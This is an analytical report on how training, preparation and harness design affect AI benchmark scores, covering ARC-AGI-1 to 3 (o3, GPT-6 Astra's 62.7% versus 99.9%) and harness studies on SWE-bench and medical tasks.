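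*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Several agents work separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder compressed the model to fit the contest's four small GPUs and trained it further on records of its own runs, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The system scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

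In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) reached 56.67% with the same model under the same hardware and time limits. The 30-point gap between the two entries came from their developers' work on the model and the system around it. Much of this work contained little information about the puzzles, since compressing a network or managing its memory would help with almost any long task.

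Nguyen and Trinh's results for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, show how misleading a large gain can be. They fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own successful solutions to ARC puzzles and built a procedure for making good use of the twelve-hour time limit. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of the procedure. But the ARC Prize Foundation had already measured 42.4% for the original model without the time limit, so the engineering had mainly recovered ability that the model couldn't show within twelve hours.

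That 42.4% is also well above NVARC's winning score of 24% a year earlier, and nobody had prepared the model for the contest. Between 2025 and 2026, the strongest approach moved from small specialised models to general ones. But the developers of general models may have trained them on ARC puzzles too, so the shift doesn't show that preparation has stopped mattering.

On ARC-AGI-3, where entrants had only 25 public games to study, Frieder's system did not train on the test games. Its agents tested ideas about a game's rules and kept notes on what they had confirmed, and it scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs described a similar approach at a June 2026 milestone, and ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made its agent worse. The same two teams led both contests, which may mean that their methods carry over from puzzles to games, or equally that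 they are good engineers who could build a strong entry for either one.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI's o3 caused a public argument about whether training on ARC puzzles spoils an ARC score. In December 2024, a preview version scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than every earlier language model. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles and scored much lower.

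| Version | Direct training on ARC puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, lower computing budget | Yes | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, about 172 times as much computing | Yes | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | No | 41% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning | No | 53% |

Chollet did not think training on the public puzzles undermined the result. Those puzzles exist to teach test-takers the format and the basic concepts, and as far as Chollet could tell, OpenAI had not also generated synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) argues that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered by combining what it knew into a new solution while working on a puzzle. It also argues that more computing power alone could not have produced such results with GPT-4.

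OpenAI played down the preparation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the announcement that the company had not targeted the benchmark. An OpenAI researcher later said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. Even if that is true, 300 puzzles in exactly the right format could have helped o3 a good deal.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected mainly to comparing the model with people, who can solve these puzzles without first studying hundreds of them. Thom Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, accepted that training on a training set is normal, but had hoped that a system approaching human-level generality would no longer need it.

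Comparing two copies of o3 that differed only in whether they had trained on ARC could settle the question. The ARC Prize Foundation said in 2024 that it had not tested an untrained copy, and the released o3 is not a suitable substitute because it differs from the earlier version in more than its ARC training. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) lists four other differences: the released o3 is a different model, can process images, uses less computing power for each answer, and had further training for use in chat and other products. At medium reasoning, it also returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation counted the other seven as wrong.

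The released version of o3 still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 5%. Most of the improvement over earlier models therefore seems not to have required deliberate ARC training, although the released o3 had probably been trained on some ARC material from the web. However, it scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, so whatever it had learned to do on the first set helped it little on the second.

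### When practice replaces adaptation

A year after the o3 announcement, the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and noticed that the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours for those digits. The foundation's prompt contained only grids of digits, without the colour code or the name of the benchmark. The model must have recognised the format and reproduced the code from its training.

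The trace is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data contained ARC material, but it shows little about how much that material helped. The colour code appears in many public programs and papers, and knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. As with the altered video games, testers could learn more by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, the model would have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in the hidden sets. The foundation believes that this has happened with both puzzle benchmarks, intentionally or not, and that models have therefore had more than exposure to a few web pages. The only direct evidence it offers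 is the Gemini trace.

Nguyen and Trinh wrote a small puzzle language that can illustrate how such practice replaces adaptation. Each rule selects a shape (50 ways), alters it (48 ways) and draws the result (27 ways), under one of two definitions of which cells are connected. That makes 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 rules. Suppose a hidden test used only this language and a model had practised on every rule. For each new puzzle, the model would only need to recognise which rule was in use. That takes about 17 bits of information, which a few example grids can easily provide. The model could get a perfect score on puzzles it had never seen, even if it could not learn new rules.

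People write the real ARC puzzles, so no short formula generates them, and they are harder to cover. Nguyen and Trinh tried to cover them with a larger version of the language. They built 12,000 distinct rules and 95,993 puzzles and used them to train NVARC's released model further.

| Further training of NVARC's model | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| About 96,000 synthetic puzzles together with the real ones | 28.61% |
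| 1,920 records of real public puzzles | 31.72% |

Scores from identical runs varied with a standard deviation of about two points, so the synthetic puzzles had no detectable benefit, while a far smaller set of real puzzles probably helped. The synthetic puzzles differed from ARC in simple ways. For example, the output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of synthetic pairs, compared with 70% of pairs in the public evaluation set. A large number of practice puzzles is therefore not enough. Someone has to know how they should resemble the test, and that knowledge is a human contribution even when a program writes every puzzle.

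The foundation's remedy is to make hidden tasks differ systematically from any public examples. This makes targeted practice less effective, but it also requires the test-taker to generalize further from the examples and makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Testers can give every model the same amount of preparation instead of trying to keep preparation out. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. They do not consider this cheating, unlike training on the test's actual questions. But developers do it to different degrees, so a comparison between two models may reflect how much each was trained on the test's tasks.

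They studied 56 openly available language models on two benchmarks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. They described each model's accuracy with the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above chance, α is how quickly accuracy rises after that, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important term is θ, which measures how much better the newer models do with the same computing power.

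At first θ was clearly positive on both MMLU and GSM8K, which suggested that developers had found better ways to train models. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. The older models were able to reach the same scores, but had originally been trained less on these kinds of tasks.

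Another experiment suggested that the newer models had partly learned a question format. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each complete answer, and the newer models had no clear advantage under this method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models outperformed the older ones.

Equal preparation also changed the evidence for "emergence", the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models that had scored at chance on MMLU scored above chance after this preparation, so the ability appeared in smaller models and grew more smoothly with size.

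Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Different benchmarks ordinarily rank the same models quite differently. When each model was first trained on a benchmark's own training questions, the rankings agreed much better, and one underlying factor accounted for most of the differences between models. This is encouraging for measuring general ability, because after this training a model's rank on one benchmark helps predict its rank on others.

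However, if a newer model does well at school maths because its developers taught it to reason better, training the older models on 600,000 maths problems may hide that difference too. Equal preparation measures how good a model can become at a known kind of task, whereas ARC is meant to test how it performs without such practice. The method also requires access to the model's weights and enough suitable training questions, so outsiders can rarely apply it to the leading commercial models.

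### Buying expertise one domain at a time

AI companies prepare models for paid work much as ARC entrants prepare them for puzzles. The companies hire specialists to write questions, example answers and marking guides. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models.

Companies also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to refund a particular order, and a program that checks whether the right customer got the money. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments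 over the following year.

Critics see this as the 2020 grid operations on a much larger scale, with people engineering one domain after another and storing the result in the model's weights instead of in code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that people don't need a training phase to rehearse every piece of software they might use at work. He reasoned that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in teaching them to use spreadsheets and web browsers beforehand.

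Chollet and colleagues argue that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, still depends on how well its training data covers the domain. Reasoning models improved greatly in 2025 at abstract puzzles, Olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, but in each case the training data covered the domain well and a computer could check the answers. Providing such data and a way to check answers for a new domain takes expensive human work.

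Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argued the opposing case in a 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples because it had trained on so much varied text. Mechanize predicts that reinforcement learning will follow the same course, and that a model trained in enough different environments will quickly pick up new ones. Mechanize profits if AI companies believe this, but GPT-3's history makes it plausible.

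The two sides disagree about how much human effort each additional domain will take. Suppose a model needs 1,000 expert-written tasks to become competent with its first accounting program. If it needs another 1,000 for the tenth, the training is ordinary engineering that has to be repeated for each product. If it needs only 20 for the tenth and none for the fiftieth, the earlier training has produced a more general ability. AI companies have the records to calculate how the number of tasks changes with each new program, but outsiders usually see only the final scores.

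### Does the training carry over?

Public experiments suggest that training carries over better to some domains than to others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on about 92,000 problems from six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with training in those domains. The researchers noted that mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining data, while the other three domains are rare. Training may therefore produce some of the apparent transfer by helping a model use knowledge it already had.

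ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, provided a larger, uncontrolled test. Its games use coloured grids and the same basic concepts as the puzzles. At launch, leading models scored below 1% on the games, though they had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2. By November the best models exceeded 90% on both benchmarks, at least under favourable test conditions. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that many other models remained strong on the puzzles and very weak on the games.

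| Model (autumn 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.3% | 2.82% |

These models' puzzle scores would have been a poor guide to how they would do in a new format. This could be because practice on familiar puzzles had raised the scores, but it could also be because the games test different things. The games require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not, and their scoring penalises players who take many more actions than people do. A model could therefore infer the rules well and still score close to zero.

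The leading models' rise from under 1% to over 90% in eight months is just as hard to interpret. Broad improvements in reasoning and planning may have carried over to the games, but the format had been public since March, so developers also had time to build similar games and train on them. A model's first attempt at a format that nobody outside the foundation has seen would be better evidence of general ability, but each benchmark can provide that evidence only once.

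## Why did the same model score 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

A model's score can change a lot without further training. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 hidden games in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Neither harness gave it hints about the games. The main difference was how much the model could remember from one move to the next, and people disagreed about whether a fair test should provide that memory.

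### An unfamiliar game with no stated goal

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

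As in the earlier puzzles, the designers avoided letters, numbers and pictures of real objects. They also used a practical test for variety: two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test uses the idea behind Chollet's formula, that things with a lot in common have a short joint description.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* notes that these people got the same prompt and list of available actions as the models.

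The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official scores and 55 fully private games for the Kaggle contest. Scores from different sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which fits the paper's description better.

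### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves a system needs with a human baseline. For each completed level, it is

level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves and a machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that find the answer by trying almost everything. In official runs at launch, it also stopped any system that used five times the human median number of moves on a level. The machine in this example would therefore not have finished, and the lowest score for a completed level was about (1/5)² = 4%.

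Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. Suppose a system takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck. Each completed level earns 25%, and the whole game earns 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%. A system can therefore make considerable progress and still get a low score. A system that needs fewer moves than the baseline gets a limited bonus, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

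An average person would score far below 100%. The foundation sets the baseline for each level using only testers who finished it, and takes their upper-median result, such as the third-best of five. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48%.

Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a system can reason for hours or run thousands of lines of code without losing points. A harness that lets a model write its own copy of a game and practise there can raise the score a lot, because mistakes in the copy don't count.

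### The launch policy

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it wanted official scores to measure how a model does the first time it sees the games, like a person walking into the foundation's testing centre. It gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, and said official scores would not use a harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.5%.

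The foundation meant these rules to prevent both task-specific and domain-specific overfitting. It would never publish official scores on the public games, and it excluded harnesses that people had designed for games of this type. Developers of those harnesses could report their own scores on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation warned against treating these scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

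But some software still had to send each frame to the model, collect its reply and determine how much of the earlier conversation to include in the next request. The official runs therefore used a harness, though a very simple one, and its handling of earlier messages later became the main point of dispute.

ARC Prize also changed the prompt. In June, when Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%, it added wording that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization would not retest six earlier models, since this would have cost about $40,000. Official scores from before and after the change therefore come from slightly different tests.

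### What the Duke experiment shows

The foundation based its launch policy partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let a model write Python code to search a record of its past moves, so the model did not have to keep every frame in its prompt.

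The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of TR87, a public game, from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, another public game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, since the harness did not change the model.

The foundation also concluded that engineered harnesses' results on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. TR87 is odd evidence for this, because it was not one of the three games the team had worked with. The harness apparently helped enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. The foundation picked these two games to illustrate the extremes, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

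ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives a rough idea. It lists an agent from the same Duke team with a self-reported score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if the agent scored 100% on all three practice games, its average on the other 22 must have been at least

(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 43%

This would be strong evidence that the help carried over, provided the team had not studied more of the games before submitting this agent. Even then, it would only show that the harness worked on other public games. The foundation deliberately gave the private games different mechanics, and results on neither set show whether the harness would help with anything other than games.

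### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Soon after the launch, the AI company Symbolica claimed a score of 36% on the public games with a harness that it called general. Some online commenters pointed to the harness's prompts and replied that it was specific to the benchmark. One agent directs the work without making moves, while other agents play and send back short summaries. This design would suit many kinds of long task, but it can still come with prompts written for these games. If the commenters were right, the whole system was a task-specific harness, even though much of its code could be used elsewhere.

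By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reported scores of 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program. The harness checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and the model then plans its moves inside the program. This takes advantage of the scoring rule, which doesn't count moves made inside the program.

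Some of the score came from second attempts. For the Claude result, Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80, the stronger Fable 5 played that game too, and the team kept the higher score. The GPT-5.6 Sol result used the same rule, with a higher reasoning setting for the second attempt. This rule can raise the average even if the second player is no better than the first. For example, a system equally likely to score 40 or 90 on a game averages 65, but replaying every 40 and keeping the higher score raises the average to 77.5. Human testers had only one attempt at each game. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule, and it could not have produced most of a 99% score by itself, but it makes the result hard to compare with a single run.

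Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later attempt with an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its harness saves each board in a text file and adds it to a log. Claude Opus 5 can search the log, write and run scripts, and save a list of moves for the harness to carry out. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, the size of the public set.

Strands Agents presents this as the same minimal harness that its customers use. The toolkit is general, but its published code also includes a part written for ARC-AGI-3, with tools taken from PRO-LONG, a harness by one of the benchmark's early testing partners. That part gives the model the benchmark's format for writing moves and very little information about how to win any particular game, but its designers knew what sort of test the model would face.

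The announcement compares 99.95% with Opus 5's official score of 30.16% and attributes the gap to the harness. However, the official score comes from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that ARC Prize had time to test the model at only one reasoning setting. The harness probably explains most of such a large gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. NVIDIA makes a similar comparison for its own agent system, AVO, which raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

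A public score on the community leaderboard is weak evidence of where the skill came from. ARC Prize submitted a "Human Intelligence Harness" that had as much human knowledge as possible built in, and it scored 95.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost exactly the same in Schema, where the model had to discover each game's rules itself. The leaderboard also shows that general tools are not always enough. An agent called OpenClaw scored only 5.2%, even though ARC Prize had adapted it to the games and given it a memory and the ability to run code.

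### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI accepted that the official test should exclude special tools, but objected to how the official harness handled memory. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games. OpenAI then looked at attempts by its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the official harness caused much of the model's confusion. In July, it published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

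GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the visible reply. Suppose the model works out at move 12 that clicking on a blue cell rotates a wall, but replies only with its next click. At move 13 it can see the click but not the reasoning, so it has to work out the rule again.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame contains 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 frames. A person needs about 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game, vc33. The model could therefore reach a point where it no longer saw the start of a level it hadn't finished.

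OpenAI changed both. With retained reasoning, its servers store the model's private reasoning and include it when the model makes its next move. With compaction, the system summarises a conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary, instead of deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. Neither setting gave GPT-5.6 Sol new tools or any information about the games.

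On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. Much of the reduction came from the model no longer interpreting the game from scratch at every move.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones, so the comparison can't establish which model was better. The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the official conditions were nominally the same for both companies but put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

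Chollet replied that ARC Prize still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings acceptable if they were not created for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. Companies would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought this was fine as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

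This rule was better than excluding harnesses altogether, because it depends on what a piece of software was made for and who can use it. It is also harder to enforce, because anyone can check whether a setting is available to all customers, but only the company knows why it built the setting. The foundation had predicted at launch that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, so a technique that someone develops for these games could become a general setting a few months later.

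### Standard and Provider Adapter

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own models, which for GPT-6 Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

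| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

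The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the best Standard run and the best Provider Adapter run, which used different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the difference in effort hardly matters. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the harness matters much more. With no private reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

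The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, because the model did not keep repeating work. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

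In the Standard results, Astra surprisingly scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This could be chance, since ARC Prize reports single runs. The harness might also explain it, because it throws away private reasoning but keeps the visible reply. A model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into that reply.

Other companies' models show similar gaps. The table gives the newest official scores, which ARC Prize bases on the semi-private games. Most of the scores come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

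| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 99.1%* |

The scores with an asterisk come from ARC Prize's general results list, which does not include the harness used. They are probably Provider Adapter scores, because the list's scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those models' Provider Adapter scores.

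Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness by almost 11 points, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the models. The Standard scores still do, although the gap may not reflect a difference in learning ability.

### An isolated model or a disabled memory?

ARC Prize argues that a future general AI should be able to solve these games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself which notes to keep. Giving every model the same interface also makes comparisons between companies more consistent. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards it does not reflect how the models work in practice.

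The evidence favours OpenAI on the narrower question of whether Astra could learn these games. Retained reasoning and summaries can only preserve discoveries the model has already made. The near-perfect run therefore shows that Astra could work out the rules and goals of almost all the hidden games, and that the score of 62.7% understated this ability. People engineered the memory, probably with a lot of work, but it contained almost no information about the test, so there is little reason to discount it when measuring generality.

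Comparing the models with people leads to the same conclusion. The human testers had the same instructions as the models, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. They had no notepad or way to run code. In a separate run with PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own software for the games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrolling guards would move. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter comes closer to the human conditions than either PRO-LONG or the Standard harness does, although stored text is more exact than human memory.

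The Standard harness still measures something useful, because a system that adapts well should be able to cope with an unfamiliar kind of memory. The launch prompt did include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," and Astra made good use of its notes, inventing a compact shorthand for object positions, the functions of controls and planned moves. But the prompt did not warn models that their private reasoning would disappear or that they would no longer see old moves, and a person without that warning might not take good notes either.

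A low Standard score can therefore mean that a model failed to understand a game, or that it understood the game but did not write down enough. Fable 5.2 may lead because it learns better, because it keeps better notes, or because Anthropic's training happens to suit this interface. Every model uses the same harness, but the harness may not affect them all equally.

The harness doesn't deserve all the credit either, although the title of Constantin's article credits it alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment.

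| Model | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

With similar memory features, the newer model scored about 60 points more than the older one, though on a different set of games. With the simpler harness, it scored 55 points more than the older model on the same set. Constantin notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which combines the improvement in the model with the change of harness. The table suggests that both had large effects, but these can't simply be added together, because a better memory helps more when the model makes useful discoveries.

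Neither harness accounts for the human effort that went into training. When Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, the previous official record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on data aimed at this kind of task, although Anthropic had not explained the improvement. A neutral harness would not remove the effect of such training. Developers could also train a model to take notes that work well in the Standard harness, which would raise its score without changing the harness or improving the model's understanding of the games.

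## How much do harnesses change scores on other agent benchmarks?

GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses were 37 points apart, but they came from single runs of one model on one unusual benchmark. Other agent benchmarks use more ordinary tasks, such as repairing software or updating patient records, and usually include an explicit goal. In 2026 several research groups measured how much the harness affects scores on such tasks, and their results ranged from no detectable difference to almost 50 points. Much of this variation comes from which harnesses they compared and whether they repeated their runs.

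### Separating the model from the harness

A tester can separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. For example, a tester could run two models on a benchmark, each in the same two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Harness's average | 45 | 53.5 | 49.25 |

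Model B leads by 10 points in Harness 1, but model A leads by 3 in Harness 2. A tester who used only one harness would report a ranking that the other reverses. A leaderboard that lets developers choose their own harness might list A's 55 next to B's 50, and readers would attribute the difference to the models.

On average, B scores 3.5 points higher than A, and Harness 2 scores are 8.5 points higher than Harness 1 scores. If the model and harness effects simply added together, A would score 43.25 in Harness 1, which is the overall average of 49.25 minus 1.75 for the model and 4.25 for the harness. A actually scored 40, which is 3.25 points lower. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 3.25 points. This difference is the interaction, which measures how well a particular harness suits a particular model.

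Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, add a term for chance, which testers can measure only by repeating the runs:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

To compare the terms, they square each term for every run and add up the squares. In the example, the model accounts for 10% of the variation, the harness for 57% and the interaction for 33%. With only one run per model-harness pair, though, chance can't be separated from the interaction. If each pair had run twice, scoring once 2 points above the figure in the table and once 2 points below it, chance would account for 11% of the variation.

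These percentages depend on which models and harnesses the tester picks. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to models, and adding a badly built harness would raise the share attributed to harnesses.

### Is a new harness any different from a second run?

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project.

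On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically switched 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. With two of the models, Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably solved and another did not. Where two harnesses had different outcomes in both runs, the same harness solved the task both times on five tasks, and each harness solved it once on seven, about as chance would predict.

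Four of the models also attempted the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. Cells with two figures show the results of a run and its rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

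Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

The clearest harness effect was OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Providers limit the length of a single reply, and when Qwen's reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode did not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 attempts instead of 86, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

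With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was the best harness. It solved 27 tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Luck probably inflated this lead of 14 percentage points, because it was the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Still, a buyer who chose a harness based on either model's results could easily have made the wrong choice for the other.

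The DeepSeek runs also show that a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That difference would have been significant on a standard statistical test of the second run alone, but the difference over both runs combined was not.

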